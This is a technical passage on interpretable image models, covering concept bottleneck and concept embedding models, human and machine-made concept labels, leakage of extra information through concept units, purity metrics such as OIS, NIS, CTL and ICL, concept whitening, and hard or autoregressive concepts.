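In the first task, the answer is "yes" if exactly one of two concepts is present. The concepts fully determine the answer, but the strict bottleneck does little better than chance because its task predictor computes a single weighted sum, which can't express "one but not both". Adding a second layer to the predictor would fix this without any extra information about the input.

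In the face task, each combination of eight attributes is a separate class, which makes 256 classes, but the models get concept labels for only six of the attributes. If the other two were evenly split and unrelated to the rest, knowing the six perfectly would give at most 25% accuracy. Even the ordinary network reaches only 26.8%, so the two missing attributes are not the only difficulty.

### A vector for each concept

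A concept embedding model, the design that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed, represents each concept by a vector, a short list of numbers. From the picture, the network computes one vector for the concept being present, c⁺, and another for its being absent, c⁻. It uses both to estimate the probability p that the concept is present, and then mixes them:

ĉ = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻

The crow's score of 0.40 for medium size gives a mixture of 40% of its "medium" vector and 60% of its "not medium" vector. If a person corrects the score to 1, the "medium" vector replaces the mixture. To prepare the task predictor for such corrections, training replaces each predicted score with the true label a quarter of the time. The two halves train jointly, with a concept loss on the predicted scores and a task loss on the answer.

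With 16 numbers per concept, the bird model passes 1,792 numbers to the task predictor instead of 112. The network computes both vectors separately for each picture, so two medium-sized birds can have different "medium" vectors, and information missing from the labels can affect the answer. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues plotted the vectors for "white wings", birds with and without white wings formed separate clusters. Within each cluster, birds of the same species also lay close together, so the vectors contained information about species as well as wings.

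Another result suggests that the vectors carry a lot of this extra information. With only 28 of the 112 concepts, the bird model was right 76.8% of the time, almost as often as with all 112. This helps when labels are scarce, but it also means that the named probabilities explain less of the model's answer than its accuracy might suggest. Almudévar and colleagues argue that this may make such models less interpretable than ordinary concept bottleneck models.

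### Unlabelled units beside the concepts

A hybrid model keeps one number for each named concept and adds a side channel of unlabelled units. Training does not stop the unlabelled units from storing those concepts as well. In 2020, Koh and colleagues considered a direct path from input to answer and warned that it would prevent people from cleanly changing one concept at a time.

Espinosa Zarlenga's 2026 paper proposes an additional loss to deal with this. During training, the model also computes its answer with every concept score replaced by the true label, and the loss penalises any error in that answer:

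L_int = L_Y(f(g(x), with every concept set to its label), y)

The true concepts are now available from their own units, so the unlabelled units are most useful if they carry information the concepts lack. Nothing forces the network to divide the information this way, but Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that networks tend to do so because it is simpler than storing the concepts twice.

A hybrid model with 22 bird concepts and 500 unlabelled units, trained with this loss, identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for the strict model. Its concept scores were about as accurate as the strict model's. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five units with the largest weights for each species. The hybrid and strict models shared an average of 4.31 of these five units. Two strict models trained from different random seeds shared 4.45, while a hybrid model trained without the extra loss shared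 only 2.01 with the strict model.

This is good evidence that the hybrid model uses its named concepts much as a strict one does. It doesn't show that those concepts explain most of the model's answers, because 500 small weights can add up to a large effect. The accuracy difference of nearly 26 percentage points must also come mostly from information outside the 22 labels. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that every explanation is partial when the concepts are incomplete, so people may as well have the more accurate model. That is true of explaining why a bird belongs to its species, but if each of a strict model's scores carries information only about its own concept, the scores fully explain the model's answer, even when it is wrong.

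### Experts and crowd workers

All of these designs need concept labels. The X-ray labels came from radiologists. Two graded each knee's overall severity, and a third helped settle some disagreements, but a single radiologist recorded most of the concepts. The radiologists recorded most concepts only for patients who had arthritis in at least one knee at some point, and the researchers filled in zeros for everyone else.

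Koh and colleagues also dropped eight of the 18 recorded features, including all those for cysts, because each was absent from at least 95% of the X-rays. There were too few examples to learn from, and including these features made the severity predictions worse. Even with expert labels, there may be too few examples to train a unit for a rare but important sign.

Crowd workers are cheaper but less consistent. Each bird label came from one person who was not a bird expert, and some saw a red belly where others saw a reddish-brown one. Majority voting removes much of this noise, but it also gives some photographs labels for body parts they don't show, as *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) notes.

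### Labels from vision-language models

Many recent systems replace human labels with labels from vision-language models, which process pictures and text. A language model first lists concepts that might distinguish the classes, and a vision-language model then scores every training picture for each concept. Some systems train a concept encoder to reproduce these scores, and others feed the scores directly to the task predictor.

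In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared three such annotators with human labels, using the same list of concepts for each. CLIP turns a picture and a phrase into vectors and scores the match by the cosine of the angle between them. Grounding DINO draws a box around anything in the picture that matches a phrase. LLaVA answers questions about a picture, such as whether a concept is present. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

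| Annotator | Computer-drawn shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The annotators did worst on plain shapes and colours, which are the easiest concepts for people. Debole and colleagues suspect that the drawings differ too much from the annotators' training pictures. An annotator that does well on birds may therefore fail elsewhere, and you need some human labels to find out. The annotators were fairly small models, practical to run on a whole training set, so we can't infer much from the results about how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

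A model can answer accurately even when its concept labels are bad. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) gave models random strings of letters as concepts in one test and terms from Roman law in another. The models still classified photographs from 100 classes correctly more than 85% of the time.

The explanation is simple algebra. In these models, one matrix, W_c, turns a list of image features v into concept scores, and another, W_f, turns the scores into an answer:

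W_f (W_c v) = (W_f W_c) v = W v

The two steps amount to a single matrix W, so with enough concepts the model can act as an ordinary linear classifier, whatever the concepts are called. Tapli and colleagues put a nonlinear step inside the concept encoder so that the whole model doesn't reduce to one matrix. They also propose checking a list of concepts before training by measuring the entropy of its scores for each picture. Low entropy means only a few concepts respond strongly, which they take as a sign that the list is relevant. To recover accuracy without adding unlabelled units, they train the task predictor to imitate an unrestricted classifier.

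### A few hundred human labels

A small number of human labels can make up for much of the weakness of machine-made ones. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) collected human concept labels for 340 pictures per dataset, between 0.7% and 7% of the training pictures. They discarded the machine's labels rather than correcting them one by one, but kept the vectors that the vision model computes for each picture, reasoning that pictures with similar vectors probably share concepts even if the model names those concepts badly.

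A Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts from similar examples and estimates its own uncertainty, then spreads the human labels to the other pictures. The similarity of two pictures with vectors z and z′ is

K(z, z′) = α² exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ρ²)

where α sets the overall scale and ρ determines how quickly similarity fades. At a distance of ρ it is 61% of its maximum, and at 3ρ about 1%. A new picture therefore takes its predicted concepts mostly from its near neighbours, and if it has none, the prediction is uncertain. The method uses this uncertainty to choose which concepts people should label next.

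The table compares F1 scores for concepts. "Machine labels" gives the score of the best of three existing systems on each dataset. The last two columns show the new method's scores with vectors from CLIP and from DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels.

| Dataset | All human labels | 340 labelled pictures, ordinary training | Machine labels | 340 with CLIP vectors | 340 with DINOv3 vectors |
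|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Faces | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Skin lesions | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

The new method beat the machine-labelled systems on every dataset. Its probabilities were also much better calibrated, meaning that a concept with a score of 0.8 was present about 80% of the time. On the face dataset, accuracy on the final answer was again a poor guide to accuracy on the concepts. One machine-labelled system scored 0.99 on the answer, higher than the model with all the human labels (0.96), but only 0.58 on the concepts.

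On birds and skin lesions, the new method beat the model trained on all the human labels, probably because it starts from better image features, not because 340 labelled pictures are as good as thousands. When Debole and colleagues trained a simple linear model on the CLIP vectors with every bird label, it scored about 3 percentage points higher than the new method did with 7% of those labels.

The bird test is also easier than it looks, because all birds of a species have the same concept labels. A random selection of 340 photographs would include about 165 of the 200 species, so it would cover most of the possible combinations of labels. In the X-ray data, two knees with the same severity can have different concept labels, so a few hundred labelled X-rays would cover much less of the variation.

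## Does a unit that predicts a concept carry only that concept?

A concept score can be right for every picture and still carry information about something else. Suppose a model that tells cats from dogs uses "fur" as one of its concepts. Every animal has fur, so the correct label is always 1. If the model gives every dog a score of 0.7 and every cat a score of 0.9, the fur score also reveals which animal is in the picture.

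If you read any score above 0.5 as "present", the fur unit is right 100% of the time. Write C for the true label, Ĉ for the score and Y for the answer, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The label is the same for both species, so it tells you nothing about the answer, while the score settles it:

I(C; Y) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits

I(Ĉ; Y) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

A task predictor with a cut-off at 0.8 would identify every animal correctly, but a person reading the model's concepts would see only that the animal has fur. Researchers call this extra information "leakage".

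Longer training on the concept may not remove the information about species. The concept loss is −ln 0.7 = 0.36 for a dog and −ln 0.9 = 0.11 for a cat, so training pushes both scores towards 1. At 0.97 and 0.99, the losses are only 0.03 and 0.01, but the scores still differ enough to identify the species every time.

Even perfectly calibrated scores can leak information beyond the concept they predict. Suppose half the cats and half the dogs wear a collar, but the dogs' longer fur often hides it. Calibrated scores for cats are then close to 0 or 1, while many dogs get 0.5. A score of 0.5 therefore suggests a dog, even though knowing whether the animal wears a collar would not help you guess its species.

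### Leakage about the answer and about other concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes two kinds of leakage. In task leakage, a unit tells you more about the answer than its own concept's label does. In inter-concept leakage, it tells you more about another concept. For the unit of concept i and another concept j, the conditions are:

Task leakage: I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)

Inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉ_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)

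The fur unit has task leakage. The bed unit of Rudin and colleagues, which was 0.95 with a lamp in the room and 0.90 without, has inter-concept leakage. The right-hand sides allow for correlated concepts: a bed unit may carry as much information about lamps as the presence of a bed does, but no more.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A model recommends cancer treatments from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers, so training may encode signs of spread in the aggressiveness score. A doctor who corrects that score would then also change the information about spread.

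A unit can satisfy both inequalities and still carry information beyond its concept. A unit that records the lighting passes if the lighting is unrelated to the answer and the other concepts. A unit can also pass if it loses some of what its concept says about the answer but makes up the loss with other information. Minimality, I(Ĉ; X | C) = 0, is a stricter condition that rules out both cases.

Marconato and colleagues define leakage for concepts that carry no information about the answer, as when a model has only "fur" and "tail" to tell cats from dogs. They measure leakage as how much better the units predict the answer than a guess made without looking at the picture, which is 1 bit for the fur unit. They prove that units aligned with such concepts cannot leak, because their values don't depend on anything that separates the species.

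### Concepts that have nothing to do with the task

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found leakage even when they trained the concept encoder first, without any information about the task. Joint training, which adjusts the encoder to improve the answer, is therefore not the only cause of leakage.

In one experiment, a network learned to score pictures of handwritten digits for two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Every 4 and 5 had been removed from the pictures, so every concept label was "no" and the labels contained no information about whether a digit was odd or even. A second network then learned to predict odd or even from the two concept scores alone. It was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

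Mahinpei and colleagues explain that a score depends on how far a picture lies from the encoder's boundary between "yes" and "no", and that this distance varies with the digit's general appearance. The "is a 4" scores had a correlation of −0.72 with position along the direction in which the pictures vary most. That position alone predicts whether the digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

They also made up meaningless concepts. For each concept, they gave every one of the 784 pixels a random weight between 0 and 1, and labelled a picture "yes" if the weighted sum of its pixels was below a random cut-off. The pictures showed only the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7. The table gives the accuracy for odd or even, averaged over ten runs.

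| Random concepts | From the true labels | From the concept scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Predictions from the labels alone beat guessing, probably because all the weights are positive. Each concept therefore mostly measures how much ink a digit has, and 1s and 7s have less than 0s and 6s. By the inequalities above, this gain over guessing is not leakage, since the labels account for it. The leakage is in the difference between the columns, which grows from 3 percentage points with one concept to 14 with a hundred. A network that sees the pixels directly gets 99%, so a hundred meaningless scores carry most of the information the task needs.

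*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports a similar result on artificial data whose concepts are uninformative by design. A model that passed on concept scores was highly accurate, but one that passed on only yes-or-no values was about 50% accurate.

Joint training can make leakage worse, especially when a concept is missing. Mahinpei and colleagues generated points with three independent coordinates and turned each point into seven input numbers. The concepts were whether each coordinate was positive, and the answer was "yes" if at least two were positive. They trained a model with units for only the first two concepts.

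Those two concepts determine the answer when they agree, which is half the time. Otherwise, it depends on the third. Someone who knows only the two labels can therefore be right at most 75% of the time. (The paper gives the limit as about 83%, but its own network trained on the two true labels reached 75%.) The joint model was right more than 90% of the time.

When one of the three concepts was left unlabelled, each of the model's units also predicted that concept with an AUC of about 0.75. AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so a unit that carried only its own concept would have had an AUC of 0.5. An extra unlabelled unit, added for the missing concept, didn't reliably learn it. Labelling all three concepts reduced the problem, but each unit still predicted each of the other two concepts with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.67.

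Concept whitening also leaked information between units. After whitening a layer of a digit classifier, Mahinpei and colleagues could still predict each concept from the units assigned to other concepts. Whitening makes units uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, if x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, x² is uncorrelated with x even though x determines it completely.

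### Impurity scores

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, turned this kind of test into two scores. For the oracle impurity score (OIS), they train a small network for every pair of concepts to predict concept j from unit i, and record its AUC in a table, π(ĉ, c). A second table, π(c, c), records how well the true label of concept i predicts concept j. With k concepts, the score is

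OIS = (2/k) √( Σ_ij [π(ĉ, c)_ij − π(c, c)_ij]² )

Suppose two concepts are independent, and each unit predicts its own concept perfectly and the other with an AUC of 0.8. The true labels would predict the other concept with an AUC of 0.5, so two of the four AUCs differ by 0.3, and the score is √(0.09 + 0.09) = 0.42. Squaring the differences removes their sign, so the score also rises when a unit predicts a concept *worse* than the label would. A high score can therefore result from a poor encoder rather than leakage.

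Several units together can also carry information about a concept that none of them carries alone. For each concept, the niche impurity score (NIS) excludes the units whose correlation with the concept exceeds a threshold and measures how well a network predicts the concept from the remaining units. The score is the AUC of these predictions, averaged over all concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 is supposed to mean no impurity.

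To test these scores, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues created two sets of values for five correlated concepts. In the pure set, a present concept gets a random value between 0.95 and 1, and an absent one gets a random value between 0 and 0.05. In the impure set, they divided each range into 16 slots, one for each combination of the other four concepts, so a single value reveals all five labels. Rounding the values to 0 or 1 gives the same labels for both sets.

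| Measure | Pure | Impure |
|---|---|---|
| OIS (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| NIS (lower is better) | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| SAP (higher is better) | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| MIG (higher is better) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DCI disentanglement (higher is better) | 1.00 | 0.995 |

The older measures score the pure and impure sets almost the same, including DCI's disentanglement score, which tests whether each unit holds only one factor. MIG probably fails because each slot is only about 0.003 wide, too narrow for ordinary bins to detect. OIS detects the impurity but greatly underestimates it. The impure set would score about 0.75 if the small networks could read the slots perfectly. NIS gives even the pure set 0.66, probably because the true labels predict one another and NIS, unlike OIS, doesn't subtract that effect.

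The scores also helped diagnose a failure. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a model on drawings whose background colour matched the answer's class 75% of the time. On drawings without these backgrounds, the model still predicted the concepts accurately but predicted the answer poorly, even though the concepts fully determined it. Its OIS and NIS were both higher than those of a model trained without the coloured backgrounds.

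Both scores require labels for every concept on the test pictures. OIS also needs a small network for almost every pair of concepts, or about 12,400 networks for the 112 bird concepts. Parisini and colleagues found that OIS varied a lot when they recomputed it for the same model. OIS was also well above zero for models that cannot leak in this sense, because their two halves are trained independently and only yes-or-no concept values pass between them. NIS was high for those models too, and tended to fall as leakage rose. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) still uses both scores. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) points out that neither score tests whether a unit responds to the right part of the input.

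### Leakage in bits

Parisini and colleagues propose measuring the two kinds of leakage directly, as differences in mutual information. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for concept i is

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y))

For the fur unit this is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the highest possible value. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) compares how much two units share with how much their labels share:

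ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j) / √(H(ĉ_i)H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i; c_j) / √(H(c_i)H(c_j)))

A model's overall scores are averages over its concepts. Computing them requires no helper networks, but CTL requires the correct answers as well as the concept labels. ICL is undefined for a concept whose label never changes, such as fur, because the label's entropy is zero.

Parisini and colleagues estimate mutual information without bins, using the distances from each example to its three nearest neighbours. A score is informative about the answer if pictures with similar scores tend to have the same answer. The estimate's bias depends on how many numbers a unit contains, so they can't subtract the estimate for a yes-or-no label from the estimate for a 16-number vector. For concept embedding models, they therefore compare models only with one another, without the labels as a baseline. Dividing by entropy is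 also awkward for continuous scores, because the usual extension of entropy to them can be zero or negative.

Even perfect accuracy doesn't rule out severe leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on coloured shapes, one with a weaker concept loss, and both predicted every concept and every answer correctly. When the researchers replaced all the concept scores with the true labels, one model stayed perfect, but the one with the weaker loss fell to about 33% accuracy. Its task predictor had relied on details of the scores that the labels don't contain. Both CTL and ICL differed clearly between the two models.

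The paper compared the leakage scores with this drop in accuracy across many models on each of eight datasets, after adjusting for task predictors that were too simple for the task. The correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for CTL, from 0.41 to 0.86 for ICL, and from −0.06 to 0.82 for OIS. On the bird dataset, the values were 0.72, 0.67 and 0.44 respectively. CTL had a stronger correlation than OIS on every dataset, but ICL was slightly behind OIS on three, although the paper says that both new scores did better than OIS on all eight. The comparison favours CTL because CTL and the drop in accuracy both concern the answer, while OIS concerns only other concepts.

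They then used the scores to look for causes of leakage. Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 kinds of model, and using a linear task predictor for a nonlinear task increased it in seven of nine. Raw concept scores leaked more than probabilities. A stronger concept loss reduced leakage, but never to zero, and beyond some point leakage could rise again. In concept embedding models, it increased the information that each vector held about other concepts.

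### Sufficient but never minimal

Almudévar and colleagues trace leakage to what training optimises. A unit's information about the input has two parts, one about its concept and one about everything else:

I(Z; X) = I(Z; C) + I(Z; X | C)

The concept loss increases the first part, but no loss reduces the second, so training makes a unit sufficient but not minimal. A unit that stored the whole photograph would satisfy the concept loss, provided that a further calculation could extract the concept from it. The task loss, meanwhile, increases the second part whenever the extra information helps with the answer. Despite its name, then, a concept bottleneck model has no bottleneck in the information-theoretic sense. (The obvious remedy is to penalise the second part.)

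This argument is slightly too strong when the unit's value is itself the predicted probability, because the concept loss then pushes the fur scores for cats and dogs towards the same value. But that push weakens long before the difference disappears.

To see how much unwanted information existing models keep, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some properties from the concept list and tried to recover them from the units. For a withheld property N, they trained one network to predict it from the true concept labels C, and another to predict it from those labels and all the units Z. The share of uncertainty that the units remove is

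[H(N | C) − H(N | C, Z)] / H(N)

The table gives this share as a percentage, averaged over withheld properties that were related to the answer.

| Model | Robot arm | Coloured rooms | Everyday photographs | Birds | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0 | 45.5 | 19.8 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Concept bottleneck | 28.1 | 18.1 | 18.5 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| Concept embedding | 43.2 | 15.8 | 27.2 | 3.9 | 1.1 |

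On the first two datasets, all the concept models predicted every concept perfectly, but their units still held a lot of information about the withheld properties, including properties unrelated to the answer. The concept bottleneck's units removed 7% of the uncertainty about these unrelated properties in the robot-arm pictures and 21% in the coloured rooms. The concept embedding model's units removed 16% and 41%, respectively.

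The models' answers depended heavily on information beyond the listed concepts. In the robot-arm pictures, the task was to identify an object's shape, which those concepts hardly predict. Two variants that pass on only yes-or-no concept values were right 24% of the time, while the ordinary concept bottleneck was right 99.9% of the time. Most of its accuracy therefore came from information leaked alongside the concepts, although Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful when concepts are missing.

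The bird figures offer limited reassurance. Concept labels are the same for a whole species, so the listed concepts probably determine most of the withheld ones and leave little to leak. The differences between models on the bird data are also smaller than the margins of error. On every dataset, the true shares may be higher, since a network trained to find a property can miss information that another network could use.

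OIS did better in the study by Almudévar and colleagues than in the one by Parisini and colleagues. Its rank correlation with the share of unwanted information was between 0.66 and 0.90 on the five datasets, possibly because Almudévar and colleagues included models trained to remove such information, which made the differences in leakage larger and easier to detect. OIS may therefore be good enough to compare very different methods, but too noisy to choose between two similar models.

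## How can other information be kept out of a concept's unit?

Ordinary training does not make a unit discard information unrelated to its concept. Researchers have tried rotating the layer so that different concepts lie at right angles, passing only "yes" or "no" to the task predictor, and penalising the unwanted information directly.

### Concept whitening

In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Zhi Chen, Yijie Bei and Cynthia Rudin report that pictures of different objects produced activations pointing in much the same direction in an ordinary scene classifier. The average cosine similarity between concepts was 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. If beds and lamps lie in nearly the same direction, an axis aligned with beds is also closely aligned with lamps.

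Many image networks contain normalisation layers, which centre each unit on zero and put all units on a common scale. Concept whitening replaces one of these with a step that also removes correlations between units. Let z be a layer's activations, μ their average and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how the units vary together. The whitened activations are

ψ(z) = W(z − μ), where WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

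Any rotation of the whitened space still satisfies this condition, so the method looks for the rotation Q whose axes q₁, q₂, … best match the concepts:

maximise Σ_j q_j · m_j, subject to QᵀQ = I

Here m_j is the average whitened activation over the example pictures of concept j. The constraint keeps the axes perpendicular to each other, each with length 1.

Suppose a layer has two units, a and b, each with a variance of 2.5, and their covariance is 1.5. After centring, bed pictures average (3, 1) and lamp pictures (1, 3), so both units respond to both objects and the two averages are only 53 degrees apart. The pictures vary most along the diagonal (a + b)/√2, with a standard deviation of 2, and least along (b − a)/√2, with a standard deviation of 1. Whitening measures each picture along these two diagonals and halves its value on the first, which makes the two averages perpendicular. A rotation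 of 45 degrees then puts each concept on its own axis.

| | Original units | After whitening | After rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average bed picture | (3, 1) | (1.41, −1.41) | (2, 0) |
| Average lamp picture | (1, 3) | (1.41, 1.41) | (0, 2) |

In this invented case the averages end up exactly at right angles, but with real concepts they usually won't, so the best rotation is a compromise.

Training alternates between two jobs. For most batches, it keeps Q fixed and adjusts the rest of the network to classify scenes. Every 20 batches, it takes example pictures of each concept and adjusts only Q. An ordinary gradient step would stretch or skew the axes, so the method uses a formula called the Cayley transform:

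Q_new = (I + ηA/2)⁻¹ (I − ηA/2) Q, where A = GQᵀ − QGᵀ

G is the gradient and η is the step size. Swapping A's rows and columns reverses its sign, so the update is always a pure rotation. In two dimensions, the update turns the axes by 2 arctan(ηα/2), where α is the size of A's off-diagonal entries.

The concept pictures never change the layers before Q. Concept whitening therefore finds the direction that best matches beds in a layer trained for scenes, whereas a concept bottleneck model trains the layer to detect beds. The data for concept whitening is easier to collect, because the scene photographs need no concept labels and the concept pictures need no scene labels. But an axis can only represent a concept as well as the layer's features allow. In the second layer of one network, the "airplane" axis responded to white or grey objects on blue backgrounds, and a blue bed ranked higher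 on it than on the "bed" axis.

### How pure the axes are

Chen and colleagues added concept whitening to four pretrained scene classifiers and trained them for one more pass over the data. Accuracy changed by between −0.6 and +0.2 percentage points. A small change is unsurprising because the next layer can undo both whitening and rotation. For the same reason, these operations only move information around within the layer and can't remove it.

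The average cosine similarity between concepts fell from 0.74 to 0.05. For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained a network with an extra loss that made some of its units classify the same concepts, and the similarity stayed at about 0.74. Units can therefore predict concepts well even when the layer as a whole barely separates them.

The purity test measured how well each axis ranked pictures of its own concept above pictures of 79 other kinds of object. In the sixteenth layer, the AUC was 0.99 for airplanes, 0.97 for people and 0.91 for beds, compared with 0.82, 0.76 and 0.69 in the second layer. Across 14 concepts, the axes generally scored higher than both the best single filter of an ordinary network and directions that other methods had found after training.

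This test reduces each axis to one number per picture, but the next layer receives a whole map of values. This helps explain the leakage that Mahinpei and colleagues found in their whitened network, which classified digits as below 4 or not. Its axes for "is a 1" and "is a 2" both had an AUC above 0.9, yet a small network given the full map from any one axis could identify 1s, 2s and 3s with more than 95% accuracy. The classifier's weights were also misleading, at 0.874 for the "1" axis and 0.056 for the "2" axis, although the two concepts matter equally to the answer.

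### Beds and lamps again

Decorrelation is also questionable when the concepts themselves are correlated. If the presence of beds and the presence of lamps have a correlation of 0.5, two uncorrelated axes can't both be perfect detectors. The closest pair that treats the two concepts alike includes

bed axis = 1.12 × bed − 0.30 × lamp

with both measured in standard deviations. Putting a lamp in the room then lowers the reading for "bed". This is a mild form of the colour-minus-size unit, and here the constraint itself creates it.

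The effect may be smaller for objects that appear side by side, because concept whitening computes correlations over positions in the pictures, and a bed and a lamp seldom occupy the same position. However, each position in a late layer draws on a large part of the picture. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem, giving airplanes and sky as an example. They suggest grouping related concepts into topics and removing correlations only between topics, but did not test this.

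Most axes in a whitened layer also have no label. If a layer has 512 units and seven concepts, 505 axes are unlabelled. Chen and colleagues studied such axes in a network that classified skin lesions as malignant or benign, with labelled axes for "age under 20" and "size at least 10 mm". They shuffled each axis's values among the pictures and measured how much the network's loss grew. Shuffling the age axis made almost no difference. The size axis mattered more than about three quarters of the others, but the most important was axis 76, which had no label. It seemed to respond to lesion borders, judging by the ten pictures that activated it most. This is plausible, because an irregular border is a major warning sign for melanoma, but the dataset had no border labels to test it.

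### Passing on only yes or no

The cat-and-dog model leaked because its task predictor could distinguish a fur score of 0.7 from one of 0.9. Converting both scores to "yes" removes that difference. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) call yes-or-no values "hard" concepts and probabilities "soft" ones.

Their hard model uses independent training. For a new picture, it makes 200 lists, marking each concept "yes" or "no" at random according to the concept's probability. It predicts an answer from each list and averages the answers. A dog gets "yes" for "fur" in about 140 lists and a cat in about 180, but the task predictor processes one list at a time. The predictor also learned from true concept labels, so it could not learn to use this proportion to tell dogs from cats.

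Drawing each concept separately causes a new problem because the draws can contradict each other. The crow from the bird model had a score of 0.40 for medium size and 0.55 for large. Separate draws make the crow both in 22% of the lists and neither in 27%. If every bird must be one or the other, almost half the lists describe an impossible bird. A soft model can learn that these two scores are related because it receives both at once.

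Havasi and colleagues therefore predict the concepts one after another, using the picture and all the values drawn so far:

p(c₁, …, c_k | x) = p(c₁ | x) · p(c₂ | x, c₁) · … · p(c_k | x, c₁, …, c_{k−1})

If the draw for "medium" is "yes", the probability of "large" drops to almost 0, and if it is "no", the probability rises to almost 1. Models that work this way are called autoregressive.

They tested the models on the bird photographs and on hospital records. The hospital task was to predict an early warning score from 0 to 15, using 22 concepts such as "severe fever". In both datasets, the concepts fully determine the answer. The table gives percentages, and "all concepts" means every concept was right. This is a demanding test. If a model got each of 112 concepts right 97% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all of them right for only 3% of birds.

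| Model | Birds: all concepts | Birds: species | Patients: all concepts | Patients: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1 | 72.8 | 38.7 | 45.9 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9 | 82.7 | 35.6 | 48.0 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1 | 82.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 |
| Hard, separate draws | 68.0 | 79.5 | 38.7 | 46.6 |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4 | 81.7 | 41.0 | 48.5 |

The joint model with the weakest concept loss got the full list of concepts right for one bird in a thousand, but still identified the species correctly for 82% of birds. The autoregressive model was almost as accurate on species and far more accurate on concepts.

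The bird results probably exaggerate the benefit of hard concepts. The independent soft model and the hard model with separate draws both train their encoders on concept labels alone, so their concept accuracy should be about the same. It is on the hospital records, but it differs by 20 percentage points on the birds, where the hard model trained for 150 passes over the data and the soft one for 60. The hospital records give a fairer estimate of what the autoregressive step adds, which is 2.3 points on the concepts and 1.9 on the answer. The step also made each pass over those records about seven times slower than for the soft models.

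### What a list of yeses and noes can reveal

Yes-or-no values limit each unit to one bit, but several units together can hold much more. Eight such values have 256 possible patterns, enough to give each of the 200 bird species its own. This is why Mahinpei and colleagues could use a hundred meaningless yes-or-no labels to predict whether a digit was odd or even with 78% accuracy.

All birds of a species share the same labels, so an encoder can get all 112 right by recognising the species and filling in its labels. The autoregressive model may be doing something like this, since its two bird scores, 81.4% and 81.7%, are so close. This isn't leakage when the values are correct, but it means that a correct list doesn't necessarily show that the model detected each labelled feature in the image.

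An encoder can also pass information about the class through wrong concept values. If every class had the same 112 labels, the correct list would give no information about the class. An encoder that flipped at most one value could still send 113 different messages, or 6.8 bits, while identifying one of 200 equally common species takes 7.6 bits. Average concept accuracy would drop by less than one percentage point. Joint training could produce such a code between the encoder and the task predictor even if only yes-or-no values passed between them. Separate training prevents this because the task predictor learns only from correct lists.

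Hard concepts also leave the underlying scores unchanged. Almudévar and colleagues examined the units of an autoregressive model before the conversion to yes or no, and found about as much unwanted information as in an ordinary concept bottleneck model. On the robot-arm pictures, the units removed 28.2% of the uncertainty about withheld properties, compared with 28.1% for the ordinary model. A person who reads a score such as 0.7 therefore still receives this information, although the task predictor does not.

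### Penalising everything but the concept

Minimal concept bottleneck models, the design that Almudévar and colleagues propose, act on the unit itself. They add a penalty for I(Z; X | C), the information a unit holds about the picture beyond its concept. One way to write this quantity is

I(Z; X | C) = E[ KL( p(z|x) ‖ p(z|c) ) ]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero only if they are the same. Here p(z|x) is the distribution of the unit's value for one picture, and p(z|c) is its distribution over all pictures with the same concept label. If a picture of a bird predicts the unit's value no better than the label "black wings" does, the unit carries no other information about the picture.

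The difficulty is that p(z|c) is unknown and keeps changing during training. Almudévar and colleagues replace it with a distribution q(z|c) that they choose in advance. This changes the formula to

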